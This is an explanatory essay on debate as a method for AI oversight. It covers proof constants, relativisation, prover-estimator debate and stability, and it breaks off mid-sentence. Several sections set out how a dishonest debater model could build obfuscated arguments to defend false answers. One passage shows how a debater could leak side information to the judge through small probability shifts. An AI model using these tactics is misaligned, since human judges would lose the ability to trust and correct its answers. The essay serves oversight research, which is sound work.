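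$$\big|\Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}}(x) = 1] - \Pr[M^{\mathcal{O}'}(x) = 1]\big| < K \cdot \max_z \big|\Pr[\mathcal{O}(z)=1] - \Pr[\mathcal{O}'(z)=1]\big|,$$

where 1 stands for "yes" and $z$ ranges over all possible questions. If $K = 1$ and the probability of a "yes" changes by at most one percentage point on every question, then the probability that the whole plan ends in "yes" changes by less than one point. A plan that asks one random person one question and repeats the answer has a $K$ of about 1.

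The 2024 conference version of *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* contrasts two statistics about a group's yes-or-no answers. A few errors hardly affect the share who say "yes", but a single error changes whether the number of "yes" answers is odd or even. With 1,000 people and a 0.1% chance of an error in each answer, the share should be off by no more than about a tenth of a percentage point on average, while the odd-or-even result is wrong about 43% of the time. The paper argues that asking for a statistic this fragile is hardly meaningful. A literature review whose conclusion flips whenever it includes one more study has much the same problem.

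For plans that meet the condition, the honest debater needs $O(K^2\, T \log T)$ time and the judge needs $O(K^2)$ human answers. An honest Alice with a true answer wins at least three fifths of the time, and a dishonest Alice with a false answer wins at most two fifths of the time against an honest Bob. The judge can widen this gap by repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict.

### What "constant" means in numbers

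The $O(K^2)$ human answers don't depend on the length of the plan, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues call their number constant. Their protocol sets it at

$$r = 192\, d^2 \log 100, \qquad d = \lceil 150K \rceil.$$

For $K = 1$ this gives $d = 150$ and

$$r = 192 \times 22{,}500 \times 4.605 \approx 19.9 \text{ million}.$$

Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026), in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, restate the protocol with the same constants. They use base-two logarithms to measure information, and base two would give 28.7 million here, but the original proof only works out with the natural logarithm. It uses the bound

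$$\Pr\big[\,|\text{share of "yes" in the sample} - p| \ge s\,\big] < 2e^{-s^2 r/3},$$

where $p$ is the true share. With $s = 1/(8d)$, the right-hand side becomes $2e^{-\log 100}$, which equals the intended 2% if the logarithm is natural. Holland and colleagues also give Alice a two-thirds chance of winning with a true answer, but the original theorem promises only three fifths, and its proof reaches about 0.63.

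All 19.9 million answers are to the same question, such as whether study 412 has a clear flaw. At one minute each, they would take about 166 working years. The whole review needs only 6,000 judgements, so it would be less work for the expert to make them all. With these constants, the debate saves human effort only for plans that need more than about 20 million judgements. For $K = 2$, this threshold rises to 80 million. To reduce the chance of a wrong verdict to 1%, the judge would also have to repeat the debate about 130 times.

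These constants come from a proof, and nobody tuned them for practice. The proof aimed to show that the number of human answers doesn't grow with the length of the plan, so any fixed number was enough. Most of the 19.9 million answers are needed for precision. The judge rejects Alice's probability if it differs from the raters' share by 1/600 (a sixth of a percentage point) or more, and checking a share twice as precisely takes four times as many answers.

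Hoeffding's inequality, another textbook bound on sampling error, reduces the number to about 3.3 million with the same guarantee. Using 20 instead of 150 in the formula for $d$ then reduces it to about 59,000, but also narrows the gap between Alice's chances of winning with a true answer (about 59%) and with a false one (about 44%). In practice, people might ask thirty raters and accept rough agreement, but the theorem's guarantee would not apply.

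The proof also requires honest debaters to estimate the human answers to within 1/1,200 of the true share at nearly every step. For a plan of 6,000 steps, they do this by consulting the oracle about 57 million times per step. A model can generate that many predictions with enough computing, but averaging them doesn't help if the model is wrong about people. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they may be assuming too much of the models, and ask whether an approximately correct oracle would be enough.

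Holland and colleagues show that a debater can also use the tolerance for small errors to pursue a goal unrelated to the question while still winning with a correct answer. In the caffeine review, Alice might slightly raise her stated probability of a flaw whenever a coffee company paid for a study. No single figure would be far enough off for Bob to win by challenging it, but together they would give the judge information about the industry that nobody asked for. Holland and colleagues find that the amount of information conveyed this way can grow in proportion to the number of rounds. They propose checking for discrepancies that persist over several rounds, which makes more work for the judge and only limits this particular strategy.

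Google DeepMind's *Stochastic doubly-efficient debate formalization* contains a Lean proof that the protocol for uncertain judgements is correct. It differs from the paper in some details, such as using different constants and taking random numbers from outside the debate. According to the paper, readers who are unsure should trust the constants in the Lean version. The Lean proof confirms that the theorem follows from its assumptions, but not that people behave like the oracle. Irving (2023) called the paper "just a baby step" in *Formalizing a theoretical AI safety result*.

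### Why the proof can't look inside the judge

Computer scientists have known since the early 1990s that a single prover can convince a weak verifier of the answer to any problem in PSPACE, even though the verifier doesn't trust the prover. This result is called IP = PSPACE, where IP stands for interactive proofs. Its proof doesn't work when the verifier has to rely on human judgement, so it doesn't show that Bob is unnecessary in that case.

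The proof turns logic into algebra, with 1 for true and 0 for false. "$x$ and $y$" becomes $xy$, and "$x$ or $y$" becomes $1-(1-x)(1-y)$. These formulas agree with ordinary logic when $x$ and $y$ are 0 or 1, but they also have values for other numbers. At $x = 3$ and $y = 5$, "and" gives 15 and "or" gives −7. The verifier tests the prover's claims at randomly chosen numbers like these. Two different formulas of this sort agree at only a few points, so a false claim will probably fail the test.

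To do the same with human judgement, the verifier would have to ask an expert to assess a study in which the answer to "Were the students assigned at random?" is 3. The expert can assess only real studies, where the answer is yes or no. The verifier could put 3 into a formula for the expert's judgement, but nobody has such a formula.

A result *relativises* if it still holds when all the parties can consult the same black box, whatever answers the box gives. IP = PSPACE doesn't relativise. If the box's answers are chosen at random and then fixed, there are almost certainly problems that a computer with the box can solve in a manageable amount of memory, but whose answers a single prover can't prove to the verifier. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the PCP theorem, which lets a verifier check a specially encoded proof by reading three randomly chosen bits, doesn't relativise either.

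Debate avoids this problem by having two provers compete. In the 2018 game, Alice and Bob make their statements, and the judge then applies a procedure to what they actually said. If the procedure includes a question for an expert, the question is about a real study. The argument that debate can settle everything in PSPACE and the proof for the caffeine review therefore both work with any black box, since they use only the expert's answers.

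This gives a useful test for proposed oversight methods. If a proof depends on knowing how the judge works, it probably won't apply to a human judge. The test matters less when the judge is a program whose code everyone can inspect, because the classic techniques may then apply. A method can pass the test and still fail in practice, because a single shared black box represents the limits of human judgement but leaves out any information available to the models and not to people.

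### Steps that a person could judge

Alice can write out her reasoning for Bob to challenge only if it consists of steps that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues call this both a key requirement and a limitation of their results. A person with unlimited patience must be able to read the whole record and confirm that it is correct, and the models must have enough compute to write it.

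This may not be possible for much of what models know. In a post recorded by BlueDot Narrated, Barnes and Christiano work from the hypothesis that there are broadly two ways of knowing something, by reasoning step by step and by generalising from data. A model that has seen millions of scientific papers might notice that the numbers in study 412 look wrong and correctly suspect that the results are invented, without having followed any steps it could write down. Alice might have to justify the suspicion by showing which of those papers shaped it and how. Brown-Cohen and Irving consider a case where a justification that humans can judge is about as long as the model's training data.

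They also discuss a reply based on the *extended Church–Turing thesis*, which claims that a Turing machine, a simple kind of computer, can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown (one bounded by a fixed power of the original running time). If human judgement and the model's thinking are both computations, then the human way of solving a problem should be at most polynomially slower than the model's. In that case, a version that people can judge always exists, and its length is what complexity theorists would call manageable.

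But a polynomial slowdown can be far too much. Suppose a model solves a problem in a million steps, and a version that humans can judge takes the square of that, or a trillion steps. At a million steps per second, Alice needs about 12 days to write it out. If it takes the cube, she needs about 32,000 years. Both slowdowns are polynomial, so the thesis can be true even if the debate takes too long to be useful.

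The steps must also show that the model's claim is true. If the steps were every multiplication inside the model, a person could check any of them with a calculator, but together they would prove only that the model output "the results are invented", not that this is true.

Brown-Cohen and Irving therefore add a second oracle to their theory, for things that the models can judge and people can't. Alice then writes only a short version of her argument, in steps that a model can judge. If Bob challenges a step, she expands it into steps that people can judge. This saves a lot of writing, provided that Bob knows which step to challenge.

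## Arguments whose error neither side can find

Bob can know that Alice's argument is wrong without knowing which step is wrong. *Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported that dishonest debaters can often create this situation deliberately. An *obfuscated argument* is a long argument for a false answer that contains an error neither debater can find with reasonable effort. Cross-examining Alice won't reveal the error, because she doesn't know where it is either. This is worse than the stalling that Kovařík and Carey describe, where Bob knows how to answer each misleading point but doesn't have enough turns to do so.

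The problem came up in the same human physics debates that led OpenAI's team to add cross-examination. The team recruited the judges online. To qualify, a judge had to answer five reasoning questions correctly and get at least one easy physics problem wrong. Each debater supported an answer by posing subquestions and proposing answers to them, and could give up a few points to choose which part of the argument to dispute next.

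In a 2021 interview with the podcaster Daniel Filan, Barnes explained why debaters lost points for choosing where to look for a mistake. An honest debater who knows where the mistake is wins the points back by exposing it, while a dishonest one who attacks a sound argument keeps losing points and finds nothing. But the same happens to an honest debater who doesn't know where the mistake is.

### How to build one

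Barnes and Christiano describe how a dishonest debater can construct such an argument. The debater picks a claim that is probably true if their answer is right and has about an even chance of being true if their answer is wrong. The debater then argues that the claim is true and that it implies their answer, and defends both statements in the same way. After many repetitions, the debater is either defending something true or has assumed so many false things that they can easily support a false answer.

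In formal logic, the recipe looks like this. Alice wants to defend a false statement $F$. She picks a statement $A$ that neither debater can settle, and claims

$$A \qquad \text{and} \qquad A \Rightarrow F.$$

If $A$ is true, the second claim is false, and if $A$ is false, the first one is. To defend $A$, she picks another unsettled statement $B$ and claims

$$B \Rightarrow A \qquad \text{and} \qquad (B \Rightarrow A) \Rightarrow A.$$

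She defends $A \Rightarrow F$ in the same way, using a statement $C$. Exactly one of her four new claims is false, and to someone who knows nothing about $A$, $B$ and $C$, each is equally likely to be the false one. After ten rounds she has 1,024 claims, and 1,023 of them are true.

As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, the recipe worked for every physics question they had been studying, including ones about icebergs, a train on a circular track and a ball on a string. Looking at every claim seemed to be the easiest way to find the flaw. A reader of their post noticed that, in the ball example, the honest debater doubted each part of the argument equally, like someone who knew only that the conclusion was false.

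The evidence for such arguments is thin. Barnes told Filan that the team hadn't robustly shown the effect in experiments. They had instead written a number of these arguments, looked them over, and concluded that a practised debater could produce them in general. They also hadn't systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws.

### A composite number passed off as prime

The clearest example comes from cryptography. Alice claims that a 617-digit number $N$ is prime, but it is the product of two secret primes of about 309 digits each. Numbers like this protect encrypted messages because nobody knows a practical way to find the two primes on an ordinary computer.

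Both debaters can still find out that $N$ isn't prime. Take the much smaller number 221 as an example. If it were prime, dividing $2^{220}$ by 221 would leave a remainder of 1. The remainder is 16, which proves that 221 isn't prime without revealing its factors, 13 and 17. The Miller–Rabin test, a more reliable version of this check, works quickly even on a number as long as $N$.

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) explains how Alice can defend her claim anyway. She cuts the range of possible factors into, say, 1,000 intervals and claims of each one that it contains no factor of $N$. She sets the boundaries so that each interval looks about equally likely to contain one. With intervals of equal width, both primes would fall in the first interval, and Bob would know where to look. Apart from 1 and itself, $N$ has only two factors,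 so at most two of her 1,000 claims are false.

If Bob disputes an interval, Alice cuts it into 1,000 smaller ones and makes the same claim about each. After about 103 rounds only one number is left, and the judge can divide $N$ by it. To win, Bob has to pick an interval that contains a factor in every round. If he guesses, his chance is less than one in $10^{307}$, and if he could reliably do better, he could break the encryption. He can truthfully say only that at least one of Alice's first 1,000 claims is false, and that each has about a 0.2% chance of being false.

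The judge can do the final division, but it will almost certainly show that Alice was right about that particular number. A judge who follows the usual rules then declares her the winner.

A random audit doesn't help either. Even if someone could tell the auditor whether any chosen interval contains a factor, and two of the 1,000 claims were false, the auditor would have to check 776 intervals for a 95% chance of finding at least one false claim. Without that help, the auditor can only try individual numbers, and a trillion random tries would have less than a $10^{-295}$ chance of finding a factor.

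### What the judge sees

In this example, Bob can show the judge the result of the Miller–Rabin test and a proof that the test works. But Alice can answer that his proof contains a mistake and that she doesn't know where, which is what he says about her argument. Every step the judge checks in Bob's proof will be right, and so will almost every step in Alice's argument.

Barnes and Christiano don't think this particular lie would succeed. Bob could persuade the judge that a mistake in his proof would be much easier to find than a factor of $N$, so Alice's failure to find a mistake is good evidence that there isn't one, while Bob's failure to find a factor shows very little. For many other questions, though, a debater can't show how easy a mistake would be to find, and people have believed some incorrect mathematical proofs for years.

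The physics debates had no such contrast. Two honest arguments had around 30 claims each when less than half of their trees had been written. On the final claims, the largest disagreement was between probabilities of nearly 100% and 96%. To side with the honest debater, the judge often had to be at least 99% sure of a claim, which Barnes and Christiano consider probably unreasonable.

The judge can't ban long arguments that fail if any step is wrong, because many honest arguments are like that too. The judge also can't require debaters to give the real reasons for their beliefs, because an expert may reach an answer through a shortcut based on experience and then have to construct a longer argument that a layperson can follow.

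### Why recursive debate loses its advantage

Alice can avoid writing out a full argument by writing a short one and expanding only the step that Bob disputes, but this doesn't work for an obfuscated argument, because Bob can't find the wrong step. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* shows this with its second oracle, which is for judgements that the debaters can make and people can't. Suppose Alice's short argument has 1,000 steps, and each would take another 1,000 steps to put in a form that people can judge. The full argument has a million steps, but Alice has to write only 2,000 if Bob can name the wrong step in the short argument. With a third level, she would have to write 3,000 steps instead of a billion.

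But the second oracle can also answer "I don't know", and it may do so for all 1,000 steps. A dishonest Alice writes "yes" or "no" for each step anyway and gets exactly one wrong. Bob consults the same oracle and learns nothing. To find the wrong step, he has to expand all 1,000, which again takes a million steps.

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) describes how a developer might argue that a system trained by debate is safe. It calls obfuscated arguments the main way debate could fail to reproduce the result of a much longer procedure that people could judge.

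A better strategy for Bob can't solve this if every step has to hold and human judgement is a black box. Li and colleagues prove a lower bound that covers this case. Take a tree in which each claim is true only if all $q$ of its sub-claims are, with $d$ levels of splitting and a different question for a person at the end of every branch. Even if the judge and an honest Bob work together and see the whole tree, they need at least

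$$(1-2\varepsilon)\,q^d$$

human answers to be right with probability $1-\varepsilon$. With ten sub-claims per claim and six levels, the tree ends in a million questions, and being right 90% of the time takes at least 800,000 answers. The Miller–Rabin test avoids this kind of search because it uses the structure of arithmetic and doesn't need to try candidates one by one. Nobody has a similar test for a million human judgements.

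The 2018 result about PSPACE assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who could factor $N$. For debaters limited to polynomial time, Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge can trust only answers in *MA*. This class is like NP, except that the checker may flip coins and has a small chance of being wrong. In practice, this means the debaters must be able to write out the whole argument.

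Barnes and Christiano had hoped that debaters with clever ways of thinking could unpack small parts of an enormous argument as needed, but they now call that hope overly optimistic. They think experts can often be justifiably 90% confident in an answer even when they couldn't write a step-by-step argument that establishes it for a layperson in a reasonable time.

### The same failure in amplification

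Amplification can fail this way even if nobody tries to deceive anyone. Suppose a person wants to know whether $N$ is prime, splits the question into the same 1,000 intervals, and gives each to a copy of the model. Each copy finds no factor, answers "none here", and has good reason to be 99.8% confident. The person combines the answers and concludes that $N$ is prime. Anyone who checks the tree will find that the conclusion follows from the sub-answers, and that at least 998 of the 1,000 sub-answers are true.

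It would help if the copies reported their confidence. Treating their answers as independent gives

$$0.998^{1000} \approx 0.135,$$

so the person would know that the conclusion is shaky. But an honest argument with 1,000 steps, each 99.8% certain, gives the same figure. Rejecting both means losing the correct answer as well.

A reply under Barnes and Christiano's post attributes the failure to how the question was split, because the model doesn't know how to answer some of the subquestions. If the person had asked for a Miller–Rabin primality test instead, the model could have done every step. But someone who doesn't know which questions the model can answer can't always tell a good split from a bad one without working through the whole tree of subquestions.

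### Proposed ways out

A reader of the same post suggested that both debaters write out their full arguments, in terms the judge understands, before the debate begins. Each could then quote a short passage from the other's argument and challenge it. This would stop Alice's lie about $N$, because she would have to go through more than $10^{308}$ possible factors one by one. According to the reply, this is a good suggestion and close to how debates would probably work in practice, but it helps only when the argument is short enough to write down.

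Doubly-efficient debate, in which Alice writes out every step for Bob to challenge, has the same limit. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a model that writes software. It would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance. Barnes and Christiano point out that if the debaters can write all this, a model trained to imitate a human checker could read both arguments in full, so no debate would be needed.

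Another proposal is to give Bob more time or computing power than Alice. The discussion under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that mild forms of the problem are common whenever someone asks for the best of something. Alice might spend an hour looking for the cheapest supplier, knowing that a longer search would probably turn up a cheaper one. If Bob gets two hours, he may find it. The judge could run the debate twice, giving each side extra resources in turn, and see whether the outcome changes.

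This wouldn't work for $N$. Bob has nothing to show until he finds a factor, and he wouldn't find one even with a million times the computing power. The outcome would stay the same, so the judge would have no reason to doubt Alice. To make the proposal work, someone would have to show that such wide gaps between finding nothing and finding the answer occur only in problems with extra structure that Bob can exploit.

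One might instead try to work out when obfuscated arguments are possible and distrust only those cases. Alice has to spread her possible error thinly over many steps, which is easy with factors but may be recognisably hard in other subjects. Bob could then argue that her argument is one to distrust, but his reasons may be as hard to explain as any other expert intuition. For example, a physicist who has solved many problems may feel that one way of setting up a problem will get messier than another.

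The judge could also refuse to choose. In the *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update*, a debate may end undecided if neither side makes a complete and convincing case. This keeps the judge from accepting Alice's lie, but it also lets Alice easily block a true answer. Barnes told Filan that she worries as much about dishonest debaters who can force a draw as about ones who can win, because a method that keeps producing draws is useless.

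### Planting a problem with a known solution

Brown-Cohen and Irving explored a more elaborate idea, in which Bob tests whether Alice can answer the kind of question her argument relies on. He picks two primes, multiplies them, and shows the product to a copy of Alice that hasn't seen the debate. He then asks the copy whether the product has a factor in a certain interval, which he knows contains one of the primes. If the copy says no, Bob can continue the debate on this question, reveal the prime and win. His secret knowledge is called a *trapdoor*, because it makes a hard problem easy for him alone.

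This works in general only if Bob can create a problem together with its solution, and Alice can't tell his problem from the real ones. For example, if he picks his primes differently from whoever made $N$, the copy may notice and answer "I don't know", while Alice keeps claiming to know about $N$.

Some problems are hard to plant at all. A *cryptographic hash function* $H$ scrambles its input into a string of fixed length, so thoroughly that nobody can work backwards from the output. Consider this puzzle:

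$$\text{given } x, \text{ find } w \text{ such that } H(x, w) = 00\ldots0.$$

Anyone can quickly check a proposed $w$. But to plant such a puzzle, Bob must find an $x$ and a $w$ that together give all zeros, and even one such pair is hard to find. He has no trapdoor, so he can't test whether Alice is bluffing.

A small change makes planting easy:

$$\text{given } y, \text{ find } w \text{ such that } H(w) = y.$$

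Now Bob can choose $w$ first and compute $y$ from it, just as he can choose two primes and multiply them. The reason seems to be that he is free to choose the target.

Brown-Cohen and Irving also considered limiting debates to families of problems in which each problem comes up as often as its opposite. Bob could then draw a problem and a possible solution at random. If the solution failed, he would pose the opposite problem, which it does solve. But the opposite of an easy problem can be intractable. For example, a computer can quickly tell whether two points in a network are connected by a route of at most $k$ steps, but deciding whether they are connected by a route of more than $k$ steps that never visits a point twice is as hard as any problem in NP. This restriction would therefore require debaters to answer questions that no known method can answer in reasonable time.

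A reader raised a simpler objection, that the copy of Alice could always say "I don't know". According to the reply, that answer would count against Alice only if Bob's problems were known to be about as hard as the real ones, and nobody knew a useful way to state that condition. Some of the same researchers have since turned to prover-estimator debate, in which Bob gives probabilities for Alice's claims and doesn't have to find the false one.

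### How common they are outside cryptography

Cryptographers choose numbers like $N$ because their factors are hard to find, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary questions. Brown-Cohen and colleagues still consider the problem more than theoretical. They point out that obfuscation emerged naturally in the debates between people, and suggest that debate may tend towards it in some settings. If training rewards Alice for winning, she can learn to make such arguments without understanding why they work.

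Knowledge from experience may be the most important case. Suppose Alice has learned to spot forged licences from millions of documents, and claims that her method was right 95% of the time. Barnes told Filan that in a debate, Alice would give the method's accuracy on each half of the documents, and Bob would challenge whichever figure was wrong. If the true rate is 90% and Alice gives 95% for each half, at least one figure is false, but neither debater is likely to remember the documents well enough to know which.

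However, a comment under *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* suggests that a lie about the real world will often soon contradict something else, even when the evidence is spread over a huge amount of training data. The forged licences, for example, have shipping dates, signatures and customs stamps that Bob could compare with other records.

*Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (2023) did not find obfuscated arguments to be a significant problem in free-form debates with quoted evidence, but it left open whether they would be on harder questions. Quoted evidence probably makes errors easier to locate than they were in the physics debates. People may also be worse at building obfuscated arguments than models would be.

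Nobody seems to have documented a clear case of this problem in a debate between models. The July 2026 version of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' paper still cites the debates between people as its evidence that the problem arises naturally. Debates between models have also offered few opportunities for it to arise. In Anthropic's 2023 experiments, the models argued about a passage they could reread, and neither saw the other's argument, so neither could look for mistakes in it. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* trained debaters on mathematics tasks with known answers, where an opponent can often check a solution line by line.

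The usual measure, how often the judge picks the right answer, wouldn't reveal this problem. A judge may choose wrongly because the honest debater couldn't find the error, or because the debater found it and the judge didn't believe it. To tell these cases apart, researchers could ask the honest debater after each loss which step was wrong. If it can't say, they could check whether a debater with far more computing time can.

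## Accepting only arguments that survive a few wrong steps

An obfuscated argument works because one wrong step among a thousand makes the conclusion false, and Bob can't find that step. If the conclusion would survive many wrong steps, Alice has to tell many lies to defend a false conclusion, and Bob may find one by picking a step at random. So the judge could refuse arguments whose conclusion depends on every one of many uncertain steps, and accept only those that tolerate some errors.

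Li and colleagues illustrate this with a survey of published papers. Suppose the judge will accept that caffeine improves learning if more than half of the papers on the subject are sound and support it. Alice says that two thirds are. If the true share is half or less, she has lied about at least $2/3 - 1/2 = 1/6$ of all the papers. Bob doesn't know which ones, but he can pick at random from the two thirds that she counts as support. The chance that he hits a lie is at least

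$$\frac{1/6}{2/3} = \frac{1}{4}.$$

Eleven picks find a lie more than 95% of the time, even if there are thousands of papers.

Now suppose Alice says that 50 out of 99 papers support the claim. A single lie is enough to create that majority. If Bob checks one of the 50 at random, he has only a 2% chance of finding the lie, and he has to check all 50 to be sure of finding it. A judge who follows the new rule rejects this argument, even if Alice is telling the truth.

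### Estimating instead of finding the error

Brown-Cohen and colleagues built a protocol on this idea in 2025, called *prover-estimator debate*. Alice, the prover, splits a claim into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, only has to say how likely they are to be true. Alice then chooses where the debate continues, which in earlier protocols was Bob's job. One round goes like this:

1. Alice says whether Bob's probability for the current claim is too high, too low or about right.
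2. She splits the claim into sub-claims.
3. Bob gives a probability for every combination of true and false sub-claims.
4. A random draw from Bob's probabilities supplies answers to the sub-claims, and an agreed rule turns them into an answer to the current claim. Alice is paid according to how far this answer lies from Bob's earlier probability, in the direction she named.
5. Alice picks one sub-claim, which becomes the current claim in the next round.

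In the last round, a human judgement replaces the random draw. Alice's reward with $k$ rounds left is

$$r_k = \rho^{-k}\, a\,(z - \hat{p}),$$

where $\hat{p}$ is Bob's probability, $z$ is 1 if the answer is "true" and 0 if it is "false", and $a$ is 1, −1 or 0 for "too low", "too high" or "about right". Bob gets the opposite amount. The number $\rho$ measures how sensitive the argument may be to errors. If $\rho = 4$, each round counts four times as much as the one before. Alice also gets a small payment at the start if a draw from Bob's first estimate agrees with her answer.

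Take Alice's false claim that none of her 1,000 intervals contains a factor of the 617-digit number $N$. Bob says that two of them do and that any two are equally likely, which gives each interval a 99.8% chance of being empty. Alice could pick an interval and say that 99.8% is too low. If the truth about the interval settles the bet, she gains 0.002 when it is empty and loses 0.998 when it isn't, so on average she gets

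$$0.998 \times 0.002 - 0.002 \times 0.998 = 0.$$

She can gain only if she knows something about where the factors are, and Bob, who has the same abilities, could then have used that knowledge too.

Few other questions have odds this simple. The general proof shows that Bob can always give probabilities that Alice can't, on average, tell from the truth, using computation proportional to hers. But the amount of computation also includes a factor of $2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of sub-claims per split. This factor is about a billion for ten sub-claims and about $10^{89}$ for 99, so the guarantee is practical only when each split produces a few sub-claims.

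The proof builds Bob's strategy by repeatedly correcting his estimates wherever Alice could distinguish them from the true answers. Nobody can run this procedure, because it needs those answers. The proof shows that a good enough strategy exists, but training would have to find it some other way.

### Stability

Bob can also abuse his freedom to be vague. Suppose Alice has a correct argument with 1,000 steps, all of them necessary. Bob says the conclusion is certainly false because exactly one step is wrong, and that each step is equally likely to be the wrong one. He gives each step a 99.9% probability of being correct, so Alice can accuse him of being off by only 0.1 percentage points on any step. If she splits a step into another 1,000, he can shrink the error to one in a million.

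To prevent this, the proof requires honest arguments to be *stable*. Imagine a random process that garbles the correct answers to the sub-claims, such that each one comes out wrong with probability at most $\varepsilon$. The errors may be linked in any way. A split is $\rho$-stable if, for every $\varepsilon$ and every such process,

$$\Pr[\text{the conclusion changes}] \le \rho\,\varepsilon.$$

If two thirds of the papers support the claim about caffeine, $\rho$ is 4. To deny the claim outright, Bob must then be wrong by at least 25 percentage points about some paper, and Alice picks that paper. After three levels he must still be off by at least 1/64, and the growing rewards make up for the shrinking error. For the argument with 1,000 necessary steps, $\rho$ is 1,000.

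With $d$ levels of splitting, an honest Alice who has a $\rho$-stable argument and can answer all its sub-claims earns on average at least $\rho^{-(d+1)}$, whatever Bob does. Against a suitable Bob, an Alice who sometimes lies earns on average little more than that amount times the share of questions she answers correctly, so lying doesn't benefit her, even if she uses unstable arguments. But an honest Alice whose only argument is unstable may get no reward. In proof terms, the protocol needs stability for completeness but not for soundness.

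### Averages, and who moves first

These guarantees hold on average over the questions that come up in training. With three levels, $\rho = 4$ and the paper's error parameter at 1%, the main result implies that a trained Alice answers more than 95% of questions correctly. This requires that all but about one question in 25,600 have a stable argument, and that Alice be able to answer all the sub-claims just as reliably. The theorem doesn't identify which questions she gets wrong, so a regulator judging one company can't tell whether its case is among them.

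The result also describes a *Stackelberg equilibrium*, in which one player commits to a strategy first and the other chooses the best reply. Alice goes first here, because the proof constructs Bob's probabilities for one particular Alice, and those probabilities may fail against an Alice who plays differently. Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore recommend updating Bob several times in training for every update to Alice, so that she always faces an opponent who has adapted to her current strategy. A stronger result would show that honesty is a *dominant strategy*, meaning the best choice whatever the other player does.

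Bob must also be about as capable as Alice. When a reader asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob doesn't, Irving replied that a much stronger or very different Alice could make arguments that Bob can't defend against.

### Whether this solves the original problem

That exchange took place under *Prover-Estimator Debate*, the post in which Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) announced the protocol. They called the protocol robust to obfuscated arguments but left open whether most questions have stable arguments in practice. Beth Barnes, who had described the problem of obfuscated arguments in 2020, was impressed by the mathematics but didn't think it should much change anyone's view of whether they are a problem for methods that split questions up. She also found the paper's title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, a bit misleading and expected it to change,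 but the July 2026 revision still has it.

Barnes argues that a judge could always avoid being fooled by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She and Christiano had asked for a way to distinguish obfuscated arguments from honest ones that look the same. In her view, the new protocol doesn't do this for their original examples, and its stability condition excludes any honest argument that needs all its steps.

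Irving agreed. He wanted more experiments with human debaters, and datasets designed to bring out obfuscated arguments, because later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, suggested that the result should still be significant news to most people who knew about the problem, if they hadn't realised that it threatens only completeness.

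There is little disagreement that the protocol removes the reward for obfuscation by giving up on some true answers. How many true answers are lost depends on how often debaters know something for which they have no compact, stable argument. Barnes thinks examples are easy to find, such as a model that has learned to translate a language without seeing a translation, but that such cases may be rare. She also suspects that the honest debaters in the physics experiments could have made their arguments more stable by using more independent lines of evidence.

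### Letting Bob pick at random

In October 2026 Li and colleagues published a simpler protocol that works for the same kind of argument. Everyone agrees beforehand on a rule for combining sub-claims, such as a majority vote, and on a limit for $\rho$. Each level then has three steps:

1. Alice splits the claim and says which sub-claims are true. Under the rule, her answers have to yield the conclusion she is defending, or she loses.
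2. Bob calculates how sensitive that conclusion is to errors in her answers. If $\rho$ exceeds the limit, she loses.
3. Otherwise, Bob picks a sub-claim at random, with probabilities that come from the same calculation, and Alice has to defend her answer to it.

After $d$ levels, a person judges the last sub-claim, and Alice wins if the person agrees with her.

The measure of sensitivity is called *fractional block sensitivity*, and it equals the $\rho$ in the stability condition. $1/\rho$ is the best chance Bob can guarantee of picking a lie in one try, whichever lies Alice used to reach a false conclusion.

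To calculate it, call a set $B$ of sub-claims *sensitive* if reversing Alice's answers to exactly those sub-claims would reverse the conclusion. Bob gives each sub-claim $i$ a weight $t_i$. Every sensitive set must have a total weight of at least 1, and he makes the overall total as small as he can:

$$\rho = \min \sum_i t_i \quad \text{subject to} \quad t_i \ge 0 \text{ for every } i, \quad \sum_{i \in B} t_i \ge 1 \text{ for every sensitive } B.$$

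This is a *linear program*, a standard kind of optimisation problem. The usual definition of fractional block sensitivity is a mirror image of it, which puts weights $w_B$ on the sensitive sets and always has the same solution value:

$$\rho = \max \sum_B w_B \quad \text{subject to} \quad w_B \ge 0 \text{ for every } B, \quad \sum_{B \ni i} w_B \le 1 \text{ for every } i.$$

If Alice's conclusion is false, the sub-claims she has lied about form a sensitive set, because correcting all of them would reverse the conclusion. The weights of these sub-claims therefore sum to at least 1, out of a total of $\rho$. Bob picks sub-claim $i$ with probability $t_i/\rho$, so he picks one she lied about with probability at least $1/\rho$.

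Say there are 99 papers and Alice counts 66 as support. A sensitive set must include at least 17 of the 66, because the count has to fall to 49 to lose the majority. Bob gives each of the 66 a weight of 1/17, so $\rho = 66/17$, or about 3.9. (With an exact threshold of one half, as in the first calculation, it is 4.) If Alice counts only 50, each is sensitive on its own and needs a weight of 1, so $\rho$ is 50.

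The weights can differ. Suppose the rule also requires that one particular trial assigned its students at random. This sub-claim gets a weight of 1, $\rho$ rises from 3.9 to 4.9, and Bob picks that sub-claim about a fifth of the time. But for an arbitrary rule, 99 sub-claims could have an astronomical number of sensitive sets, so the agreed rule should be simple enough for Bob to do the calculation.

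Bob only has to understand how Alice's argument fits together, not work out which of her answers are false, so it doesn't help Alice to be cleverer than he is. An honest Alice with a sufficiently robust argument always wins. If her conclusion is false, she loses with probability at least $\rho^{-d}$ per run, whatever she does. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for both sides once they repeat the debate often enough. This guarantee holds for each question separately, though Brown-Cohen and colleagues had believed that an average over questions was necessary.

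### What the repeated runs cost

Suppose Alice splits the claim about caffeine into 99 papers, each paper into 99 sub-claims about its data and methods, and each of those into 99 more. The tree then has $99^3 = 970{,}299$ questions at the bottom. If she claims two-thirds majorities throughout, a single run catches a false conclusion with probability at least $1/4^3 = 1/64$. To catch it with 95% probability, Bob needs 191 runs, since

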